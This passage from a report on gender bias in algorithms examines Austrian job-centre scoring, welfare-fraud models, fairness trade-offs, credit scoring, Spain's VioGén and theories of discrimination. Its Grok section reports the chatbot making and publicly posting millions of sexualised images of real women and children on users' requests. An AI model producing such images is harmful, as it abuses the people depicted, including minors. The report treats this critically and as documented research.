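A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and higher totals give higher probabilities. An official then chooses the cut-offs and decides what happens to people in each range of scores. That decision determines whether a low score harms someone.

### Austria's job-centre score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to score job seekers across the country from January 2021. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) gives an equation for the chance that a newly unemployed person would work for at least 90 days in the next seven months. Its baseline is a young Austrian man in good health who left school at the minimum age, worked in services and had not been unemployed in the previous four years. He gets 0.10 points. Being a woman takes off 0.14 points, and having caring duties takes off another 0.15, but only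 for women. Being 50 or older takes off 0.70.

One short spell of unemployment in those four years adds 0.65 points, perhaps because the person has already shown that they can find work again.

| | Points | Chance of work | Chance of work with one earlier short spell of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.10 | 52% | 68% |
| Woman | −0.04 | 49% | 65% |
| Woman with caring duties | −0.19 | 45% | 61% |

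The AMS planned to put people with a short-term chance of finding work above 66% in group A, which would get less support because they would probably find work anyway. People with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in two years would go in group C. The AMS would pass them to outside providers and spend less on them. Everyone else would go in group B, which would get most of the expensive training.

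In the last column, the man falls into group A and both women into group B, so losing points for being women gets them more support. At the lower cut-off, a woman could lose support if a similar penalty moved her out of group B. The published equation covers only the short-term chance, so it doesn't show how large that penalty was.

Holl and colleagues also report that, among 440,000 cases with complete employment records, the model put 39% of men's cases and 21% of women's in group A, and 3% of men's and 5% of women's in group C. The remaining 58% of men's cases and 74% of women's were in the best-supported group. These figures don't support the common claim that the score would have cut women's support overall, although a slightly larger share of women than men would have ended up in group C. The figures exclude people with gaps in their records, such as those returning to work after a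 long break, for whom the AMS had separate models.

The AMS defended the coefficients as the "harsh reality" of the labour market, and said it applied the caring penalty only to women because the data showed little effect on men. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, an analysis of the system's documents, disputes this defence. If people in group C get less help, fewer of them will find work, and the next version of the model will be trained on that result. The AMS could also legally collect data on how employers recruit, but used none in the model. The system therefore lowered a woman's score because of how employers had treated other women, without identifying those employers.

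The plan was also weak because a person's chance of finding work doesn't show how much a training course would improve that chance. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* evaluated the Austrian model and found that moving money from group C to group B would not bring the efficiency gains the AMS wanted, because employment programmes had a stronger effect on people with poor prospects.

A score can also harm women by being too optimistic. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the AMS model for young adults using data on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. Being a woman raised the score in this version, but having children lowered it for women. Among people who did not find enough work, women were wrongly placed in group A at a rate 19 percentage points higher than men. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that the model would have denied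 support to women who needed it. But the test set contained only about 200 people, and the AMS had said that under-25s would keep full support whatever their group. The test also left out anyone who is neither a woman nor a man.

The legal dispute was about data protection, not sex discrimination. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, arguing that it lacked a legal basis and amounted to automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, but Austria's top administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS because advisers could override the score and made the final decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land's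 *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court also noted that advisers interviewed each job seeker before deciding on an assessment.

The AMS had already deleted the system and its data in 2020. AMS head Johannes Kopf said the agency would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

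### Suspicion of benefit fraud

Unlike a low score in Austria's system for job seekers, which could lead to more help, a high score for benefit fraud leads only to an investigation. The Dutch city of Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to show bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

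Rotterdam gave Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED its machine-learning model, so they could test it directly. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model discriminated by gender and parenthood, among other traits. The people it ranked as high risk included Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the system, called it essentially "random guessing". If she is right, the city can't defend the extra suspicion of women by saying it helped catch fraud.

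The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias either. Rotterdam paused its model in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents couldn't find out whether the model had flagged them.

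Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for fraud checks when they claimed benefits for looking after a sick child. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained unpublished data on thousands of flagged applicants and found that the model discriminated against women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

The model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women and the other groups, according to Computer Weekly. A large number of women among the flagged parents would be weaker evidence of bias, because mothers may claim this benefit more often. The agency had released little information about its systems, and the reporters went to court twice during the investigation. Lighthouse also reports that the agency had used such systems despite objections from its own data protection officer. In June 2025, the agency suspended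 the model after Sweden's data protection authority intervened.

These audits don't show why the models flagged women more often. One possible reason is that the agencies had investigated mothers more closely in the past, so the training data contained more of the mothers' mistakes.

### Why a gender-blind score can overstate women's risk

Removing gender from a model can make its scores less accurate for women. Many American courts, for example, see a reoffending score when they decide on bail or a sentence. Women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that doesn't use gender may overestimate women's risk.

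Suppose 800 men and 200 women each have three earlier convictions and are otherwise alike on paper. Of these, 60% of the men and 40% of the women will reoffend. A gender-blind model gives all of them the same score:

(480 men + 80 women) / 1,000 = 56%

The score is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women, because most of the people in the data are men. If a judge detains everyone with a score above 50%, all the women stay in jail, although their actual rate is 40%. The model would still pass a paired test, since changing "man" to "woman" on the form does not change the score.

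With gender as an input, the model would give the men 60% and the women 40%. The developers could instead keep one score and set a higher cut-off for women, but the court would still need to know each defendant's sex. Features such as job history might capture part of the difference, but they would then be proxies for gender.

With either correction, a man can go to jail while a woman with the same record goes home. Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin, objected that his COMPAS score took his gender into account. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge and accepted that using gender made the score more accurate. Even if it does, judging people by statistics about their group may still be wrong in itself.

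### When two fair measures conflict

A tool that predicts reoffending can be equally reliable for women and men and still make unequal errors. Suppose 50% of 1,000 men and 30% of 1,000 women will reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags do reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
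| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

A man who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a woman who will not. No adjustment can remove this gap while the other figures stay the same, because they determine it:

false positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − c) / c × (1 − m)

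Here r is the share of the group that reoffends, c is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If both groups have the same c and m but different r, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are useless or perfect tools, such as one that flags nobody or one that never flags the wrong person.

Equalizing the false positive rates therefore requires giving up something else. If the tool lowered the men's rate to 17% and kept 60% of flags correct, it would miss 74% of the men who reoffend. Raising the women's rate to 40% while still catching 180 reoffenders would mean wrongly flagging 280 women, so only 39% of the women's flags would be correct.

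The best-known dispute of this kind was about race. In 2016 journalists found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups. Those records are also flawed, because they usually count arrests, and police don't catch offenders from every group equally often.

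Achterhold and colleagues cite proofs from 2016 and 2017 that such fairness criteria conflict, but found that a model can still come closer to meeting several at once. When they adjusted the rebuilt Austrian model to even out its errors, the gap between women's and men's rates of wrong placement in group A fell from 19 percentage points to 4. The model also placed almost equal shares of women and men in the group. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, and the share of group A placements that were correct fell from 50% to 38%.

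### Credit limits and interest rates

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Women and men with similar credit records generally got similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit records, for example if one has only ever used the other's card. The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and poor explanations.

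The inquiry is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with the same credit records. But women and men with the same record may pose different risks, as in the reoffending example, and a lender that treats them alike would then overcharge one group.

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) tests for this kind of overcharging by comparing how much a lender earns from each group. Auditors usually compare approval rates or interest rates, but these can differ because the groups carry different risks. Suppose a lender charges everyone 15% interest, and defaults cost it 8% on loans to men and 5% on loans to women. It earns 7% on the men's loans and 10% on the women's. The women pay more than their repayment record justifies, but comparing interest rates would not reveal this.

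The study applied this measure to about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender and found that loans to men were less profitable. The lender's model did not use gender and overestimated women's risk, so women paid more than their actual risk justified. Including gender in the model would correct the error, but American law generally forbids lenders from doing so. The result covers only people who received loans from this one lender.

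Evidence from Mexico also suggests that using gender can help. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* used data from a large online lender and a delivery app to predict who would repay. Building separate models for women and men made credit allocation fairer with little loss of accuracy.

Some lenders may have no gender gap to correct. The non-profit Women's World Banking audited Lendingkart, which lends to small businesses in India, and found that women and men had similar credit scores and chances of approval. Gender had almost no effect on loan size or interest rate. Women and men also repaid at the same rate, according to *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart*, so charging them the same did not overcharge women. The auditors used reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid. These estimates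 are uncertain because there are no repayment records for loans that were never made.

### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

In March 2018, Microsoft and the government of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, presented a system to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. The governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on national television that it could identify, five or six years ahead, a girl who was "86 percent predestined to have an adolescent pregnancy", as WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That 'Predicted' Teen Pregnancy* (2022) reports.

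The data came from about 200,000 residents of the city of Salta, including 12,000 women and girls aged 10 to 19. The data covered age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability and whether the home had hot water in the bathroom. Survey workers visited families in poor areas, took photographs and recorded where the families lived.

*About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), by researchers at LIAA, an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, describes serious errors in the method. The data used to test the model contained near-copies of records used to train it, so the model could score well by recognising records it had already learned from. The test therefore gave little indication of how well the model would work for a new girl, and the reported accuracy was far too high.

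LIAA also warned that families may hide a pregnancy from a survey worker, so the labels could be wrong. It added that the survey recorded whether a girl was pregnant or had been, so it could not show what would happen to her in five or six years.

Even if the system really were 86% accurate, that would not justify the governor's claim. Suppose 150 of 1,000 girls will become pregnant, and the system is right about 86% of them and 86% of the others. It would flag 129 girls who will become pregnant and 119 who won't, so a flagged girl would have about a 52% chance of becoming pregnant.

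Other objections would apply even if the predictions were right. The researchers Paz Peña and Joana Varon point out that the database covered only females, which they say blames girls for pregnancies that also involve a boy or a man. According to Screenshot Media's *This creepy Microsoft algorithm helped stalk girls*, they also report that the ministry worked with the CONIN Foundation, an anti-abortion organisation. Argentina's Congress was debating whether to decriminalise abortion that year.

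The government surveyed poor areas, so it collected intimate information about girls who had little power to refuse, while richer families kept their privacy. It never made clear what it would do for a girl once the system had flagged her. Supporters could argue that poor girls most needed help, but the government could have offered sex education and contraception to every teenager in those areas without ranking any of them.

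## AI and violence against women and queer people

AI contributes to violence in three ways. People use image tools to make sexual pictures of women without their consent. Police rely on risk scores that sometimes rate a woman as safe before her partner attacks her again. Data from queer people's online dating and browsing can expose them to anyone who wants to harm them.

### How image tools sexualise women

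Developers train image generators on pictures and captions copied from the web, where sexual pictures of women are common. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and colleagues audited one such collection, LAION-400M, and found that harmless search terms connected with women often returned pornography. Developers used parts of a larger successor, LAION-5B, to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified about 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. The non-profit behind both collections withdrew LAION-5B and later released a cleaned version.

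A model trained on such pictures can sexualise women without being asked. In 2022 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä tried the portrait app Lensa. Of her 100 portraits, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexual poses, while the app portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts and inventors. This was one woman's experience, but a 2023 study by Robert Wolfe and colleagues found the same tendency in repeated trials. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a picture of a teenage girl, an automatic filter rated up to 42% of the results as sexual, depending on the age in the prompt, compared with at most 9% for boys. The filter may be more likely to rate a picture as sexual if it shows a girl, and these models are old.

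Deliberate abuse depends less on such defaults than on what the developer allows, because the user asks for a sexual image. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data, block requests to undress real people, and check each picture before the user sees it. Without these safeguards, an abuser can make a sexual image of someone with only an ordinary photograph and a short request.

### The Grok episode

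Users of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, can instruct the chatbot Grok in public posts. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025 X offered users a feature that altered photographs of real people. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes how users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and how Grok posted the results publicly.

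The newspaper, the research group AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated the scale. Computer Weekly reported AI Forensics' results, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the CCDH's method.

| | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women |
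| The New York Times | Nine days from late December | 4.4 million images posted by Grok | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

The CCDH sample was large enough to make the 65% precise to within a percentage point. The figure for children is based on about 100 pictures, so sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. She treats a central estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition.

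Software helped to classify the pictures, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle News' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. These totals don't show the number of victims, because some adults may have edited pictures of themselves and one woman may appear in hundreds of images.

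X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people on 14 January. It also blocked the feature where such images are illegal. These restrictions only partly worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites an Engadget report that the separate Grok app could still undress people, and a Reuters finding that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform.

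Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and had reached no finding by its update of 14 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X tightened its age checks on pornography during the investigation. Ofcom then stopped assessing whether X met its duties to protect children from harmful content, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to block the site. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

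The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make Grok's developer, xAI, build in permanent safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, the case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

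Biased training data explains little of this episode, because Grok mostly did what users asked. Users chose to abuse people, and most of their targets were women. But the scale of the abuse came largely from design. X gave millions of people a free editing tool that published its results, and internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If the tool had refused to undress real people, the same users would have produced far fewer of these images.

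### Who the victims are

The claim that almost all deepfake pornography shows women comes from counts of online videos. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos, 96% of them pornographic, and found only women on the dedicated pornography sites it examined. Such sites specialise in famous women, so the count can't show who appears in the pictures that teenagers make of classmates and share privately.

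Women make up about 90% of the victims of image-based sexual abuse, and men about 80% of the perpetrators, according to the Gender Equity Policy Institute. These figures cover documented cases of every kind, including real photographs shared without consent. Male victims may report the abuse less often, but under-reporting would have to be enormous to reverse the pattern.

Nearly one in four women activists, human rights defenders and journalists had experienced AI-assisted online violence, according to a UN Women finding that UN News repeated in June 2026. The figure comes from *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of people in 119 countries between August and November 2025. Of the 558 women who answered the question, 23.8%, or about 133, said that to the best of their knowledge, abuse against them had involved AI. The share was 30% among writers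 and other public communicators, 28% among activists and human rights defenders, and 19% among journalists.

Posetti and colleagues distributed the survey through professional networks and civil society groups, and say the results are not generalisable. Women who had suffered abuse may have been more willing to answer, while others may not have known that an abusive message came from a chatbot. The researchers also analysed only women's answers, so the report doesn't show whether men in the same jobs face less abuse. Only nine non-binary people completed the survey, too few for separate results.

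"AI-assisted" abuse includes much more than sexual images. In a second report from the project, 6% of women said they had been victims of deepfakes and 12% said someone had shared personal images of them without consent, according to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026). At most, then, about a quarter of the women who reported AI-assisted abuse could have been victims of deepfakes.

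### Laws on sexual deepfakes

By December 2026 the main Western jurisdictions had laws against these images, but those laws differ on whether making an image is a crime or only sharing it. The table covers only images of adults, because separate child abuse laws apply to images of children.

| | Making an image | Sharing an image | Duties of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | No general offence | A crime since May 2025 | Since May 2026, platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
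| England and Wales | A crime since February 2026 | A crime since January 2024 | Platforms must prevent users from encountering such images and remove them quickly |
| European Union | Left to member states | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | Since 2 December 2026, a ban on certain AI systems |

South Korea goes further and has punished people for possessing or watching sexual deepfakes since 2024. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

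The EU ban on nudification tools is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*). It prohibits companies from selling systems whose purpose is to make sexual images without consent. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such use (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). A general chatbot such as Grok would fall under the rule on safety measures, so how the ban applies to it will depend largely on what regulators and courts consider reasonable.

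EU law has also required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A label protects viewers from deception but does little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a naked picture of her that they know is fake. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. However, that act regulates platforms, while the new ban also covers apps that have no social network attached.

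### VioGén, Spain's score for partner violence

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, the police complete a questionnaire and a program called VioGén rates her risk of another attack. Spain launched the program in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms, gives the fullest outside account of how it worked.

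The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, which an officer marked as present or absent. They included the use of weapons, death threats, extreme jealousy and the woman's fear that the man might kill her. The system adds up the points for each indicator, as Austria's job-centre score does, and the total sets the risk level. Its developers derived the weights for version 4.0 from part of a sample of 3,907 cases from autumn 2015, which they followed until April 2016.

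| Risk level | Points in version 4.0 | Police reassess within | Share of active cases in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Up to 9.4 | | 45.3% |
| Low | Up to 21.9 | 60 days | 41.8% |
| Medium | Up to 34.7 | 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | Up to 45.3 | 7 days | 0.8% |
| Extreme | More than 45.3 | 72 hours | 0.02% |

The police had moved to version 5.0 by 2021, so the points and the shares in the table come from different versions. A higher level brings more protection, such as regular patrols.

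Officers can raise a score but not lower it. They left it unchanged in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 source that Eticas cites, and Eticas concludes that the system is automated in practice. Juan José López-Ossorio, a researcher who helped develop VioGén, told ABC News that experienced officers tend to trust the result and that the tool reduces their subjective bias. Agreement in 95% of cases is consistent with both views, since officers might accept a score because it is good or because they are busy. The ministry could find out which by having officers record their own rating before they see the program's.

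VioGén covers only violence by men against women who are or were their partners, because that is how Spanish law defines gender violence. A woman attacked by her wife or a man attacked by his boyfriend gets no VioGén score.

### What the audit found

The interior ministry refused Eticas access to its data, so Eticas used public records of 126 women whose partners killed them between 2009 and 2019 after the women had reported violence. Of these women, 71 had no protection order. Eticas calls these 71 cases VioGén's false negatives, but judges decide on protection orders and the records contain no VioGén scores, so the figure combines failures by the police and the courts.

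The same problem affects the audit's most striking claim, that the system gave systematically lower risk scores to women without children. In the records, 6 of 21 women without children had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. With so few women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Whether a woman had children under 18 made almost no difference.

Eticas also argues that VioGén limits the number of extreme ratings to what police resources allow. The developers did consider police resources when setting the cut-offs. But fixed cut-offs don't tighten automatically when demand grows, and the number of women rated at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021.

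The interviews are better evidence of a weakness in VioGén's data. Eticas and a survivors' foundation interviewed 31 women it had assessed, and over 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, just after an attack. One officer told a migrant woman to go back to her country and refused her complaint. When she reported her abuser in another city, VioGén rated her at high risk. Lawyers also complained that the score fails to capture psychological abuse, although its indicators include threats, jealousy and harassment. The sample was small and came through the foundation's network, so the 80% figure may not hold for other women.

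The largest gap is among women who never enter the program. Of the women killed by partners in the areas VioGén covers, 73% had never reported the man to the police, so no risk score could have helped them.

### How often the score is wrong

In 2024 Spain had 92,000 active cases in VioGén, the algorithm police use to assess women's risk of further abuse, and 83% were rated negligible or low risk, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). About 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm. If those rates applied to all the active cases, between 6,000 and 11,000 women in these two groups would have been harmed again. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment.

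Killings are so rare that even a useful score predicts them badly. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Its developers report that it identifies 84% of homicide cases and correctly clears 60% of the others. Suppose 100,000 women report violence and 30 of them will die, which is close to the ratio of killings to police reports in early 2021:

Women flagged who will die: 30 × 0.84 ≈ 25

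Women flagged who will not: 99,970 × 0.40 ≈ 39,990

About one in 1,600 flagged women would die, and the police can't guard 40,000 women around the clock. In the developers' study, 19% of flagged cases were homicides, but a share that high was possible only because homicides made up about a tenth of the sample.

VioGén does better at predicting repeat violence in general. One study put its area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. In other words, 66% to 80% of the time, a woman whose partner attacks again gets a higher score than a woman whose partner does not. Police protection makes this accuracy harder to measure, because if patrols prevent an attack on a high-risk woman, her score looks like a false alarm.

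The fairest test would compare the score with Spanish officers' ratings of the same women without the program, but the validation figures Eticas cites cover only the score. There is indirect evidence from Britain, where officers ask a set list of questions and then grade the risk themselves. In a 2019 study of one large force, Emily Turner, Juanjo Medina and Gavin Brown found that these grades predicted further abuse poorly. Medina, who has also compared risk tools across countries, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén is "among the best things available". This suggests that scrapping the score would not make women safer, though the countries differ in their laws, records and police.

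Even a correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the police algorithm VioGén rated a woman named Lina at medium risk before her death. ABC News reports that a court had denied her a restraining order against her former partner. In the Basque Country, judges see the result of a separate tool, and *Judging the algorithm* (2022) criticises its introduction without enough training in how such algorithms work.

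Spain's government overhauled VioGén in January 2025 after criticism, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version has no "negligible" level, so every woman who reports violence now receives at least a low rating. The change spares some women from being told that the police see no risk, but it protects them only if the police also do more for women rated low.

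Choices by officials and lawmakers probably account for more of VioGén's failures than bias in its weights does. They set the cut-offs, limited protection at lower risk levels and excluded same-sex couples. The data is also flawed because some of it comes from poor answers given by frightened women. Nobody designed VioGén to harm women, and the evidence that it is biased against particular groups of women is weak.

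### Outing and targeting queer people

Data can reveal that someone is queer even if they have told nobody. In 2021 an American Catholic news site obtained commercially available location data from the dating app Grindr. It matched one phone to the home and workplace of a senior official of the American bishops' conference, who resigned. The data contained no names, but a home address and a workplace together are usually enough to identify someone.

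Reporters did that matching, and people also did most of the identifying in the best-documented cases of state persecution. A 2023 Human Rights Watch report on the Middle East and North Africa described security forces who lured queer people with fake profiles and searched their phones for photographs and messages to use as evidence, methods that did not require a model to infer anyone's sexuality.

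Software could make such searches faster and extend them to people who have never used a dating app. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a model given one gay and one straight man could tell which was which 88% of the time from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The later work on faces showed that models could also make this distinction from dating photographs. These studies show that the technique is possible, but not that any government has used it to find people.

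GATE's *Submission for the Call for Inputs to the 2026 Thematic Report* (2025), from an international trans advocacy group, also warns that attackers could find people through an algorithm's guess about their gender or sexuality, but it names nobody to whom this has happened. One of its strongest examples is that the facial recognition company Clearview AI has patented ways to scan a face for signs that someone is homeless, uses drugs or has a mental illness. A patent doesn't show that a product exists, and none of these traits is sexuality or gender identity. Another is a Brazilian survey in which 90.5% of trans activists believed that facial recognition operates in a transphobic way. This measures fear, which may or may not be justified, rather than attacks.

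People already use AI to alter photographs of famous women, such as Brigitte Macron, and present them as proof that the women are secretly transgender. The immediate target of this abuse is usually a woman who isn't trans, but the insult works only by treating being trans as shameful. As with Grok, people misuse the tool deliberately.

Less biased data would not stop AI systems from outing people, since a system that correctly infers a closeted man's sexuality is more likely to endanger him than one that gets it wrong. The risk comes from collecting and selling the data. In 2021, Norway's data protection authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent.

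## What makes gender discrimination by a machine wrong

An accurate system can still cause harm. If it correctly infers a closeted man's sexuality, it can put him in danger. Accuracy may not make a system fair either. *Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch, 2022) describes employers who hesitate to promote women because more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. Their hesitation seems unfair to an ambitious woman who has never considered leaving.

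Suppose a company uses a model to choose people for a management course. The company's records correctly show that 70% of women and 90% of men stay for five years after the course. Ana, an engineer, has no plans to leave. The model gives her a 70% chance of staying, but would give a man with the same file 90%. The cutoff is 80%, so the company rejects her. Nobody at the company dislikes women, and the model has no intentions.

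### Harm, demeaning treatment, disrespect and unequal standing

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination* (2006), would call this discrimination, because the company treats Ana worse than a man and gender explains the difference. His definition doesn't require a discriminator to foresee the disadvantage. He thinks discrimination is wrong only when another choice would have had better consequences, and he counts a benefit for more if it goes to someone who is worse off or more deserving.

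The course has a limited number of places, so a man gains the place Ana loses. Repetition causes the harm that sets discrimination apart. One rejection hardly affects a career, but rejection by most employers can end it. Treating one woman as unreliable can also damage other women's reputations. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore assesses whole sets of acts as well as single ones. This matters for software because a vendor can sell the same model to hundreds of employers.

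His account permits discrimination whenever the benefits are large enough. He accepts that even a law barring women from certain jobs could be justified in some imaginable world, though not in ours. He adds that we can still criticise a discriminator's reasoning or character even when the act turned out well. When a model discriminates, that criticism can apply only to the people who built it or chose to use it.

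Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. She doesn't think prejudice, stereotyping or a departure from merit adequately explains the wrong. On this view, a company that counts Ana's gender against her can demean her without meaning to, because it repeats an old message that women are not serious about their careers. A model that used only her working hours would be less likely to demean her, since Hellman thinks explicit classification by sex is more demeaning than a neutral rule with unequal effects. The account is harder to apply if nobody learns that gender affected the score.

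Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong because it involves an attitude of disrespect for someone's personhood. Models have no attitudes, and Lippert-Rasmussen points out that even people can form biased beliefs without thinking anyone has a lower moral status. A defender of Eidelson's account would have to attribute the disrespect to the company. That charge is plausible if managers had good evidence of Ana's commitment and ignored it because the average was cheaper to use, but it is weaker if they had no other evidence.

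Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), argues that discrimination fails, in one or more ways, to treat people as equals. Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, lists three of these ways: unfairly subordinating people, infringing freedoms they need to make their own decisions, and denying them access to basic goods. The model arguably does the first two to Ana. It helps keep women out of senior jobs, and it forces her to plan her career around other people's assumptions about mothers. A place on a management course is probably not a basic good, but a home loan might be.

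None of these accounts requires the machine itself to be guilty, but they disagree about which facts matter. If Ana's company were the only one using such a model, the model would do less harm, but its message might be just as demeaning. According to *Wrongful Discrimination*, accounts based on harm, disrespect and social inequality all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain some standard cases, and no single account is likely to cover everything.

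### The case for using averages

*Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (Schauer, 2003) defends many decisions based on group statistics. According to the Harvard Gazette (2003), Schauer argues that lawmakers may reasonably single out dog breeds that are more likely to attack, even if many dogs of those breeds are gentle.

The strongest argument for this view is that nobody can make decisions without generalising. For example, a state that refuses to license drivers under 16 turns away some 15-year-olds who would drive well. Interviewing Ana would still involve generalising, because an interviewer also relies on how similar people have turned out. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that managers can judge individuals so badly that relying on a group average would be more accurate. Hinsch likewise thinks that computational profiles may be fairer than human ones, though he accepts that an accurate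 profile can still be unfair.

The average can also be useful. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 100 places, and their files are otherwise alike. If the company takes only the men, it can expect 90 to stay. If it takes 50 women and 50 men, it can expect 35 + 45 = 80 to stay. The company keeps ten more managers by using gender, but it also turns away all 70 women who would have stayed.

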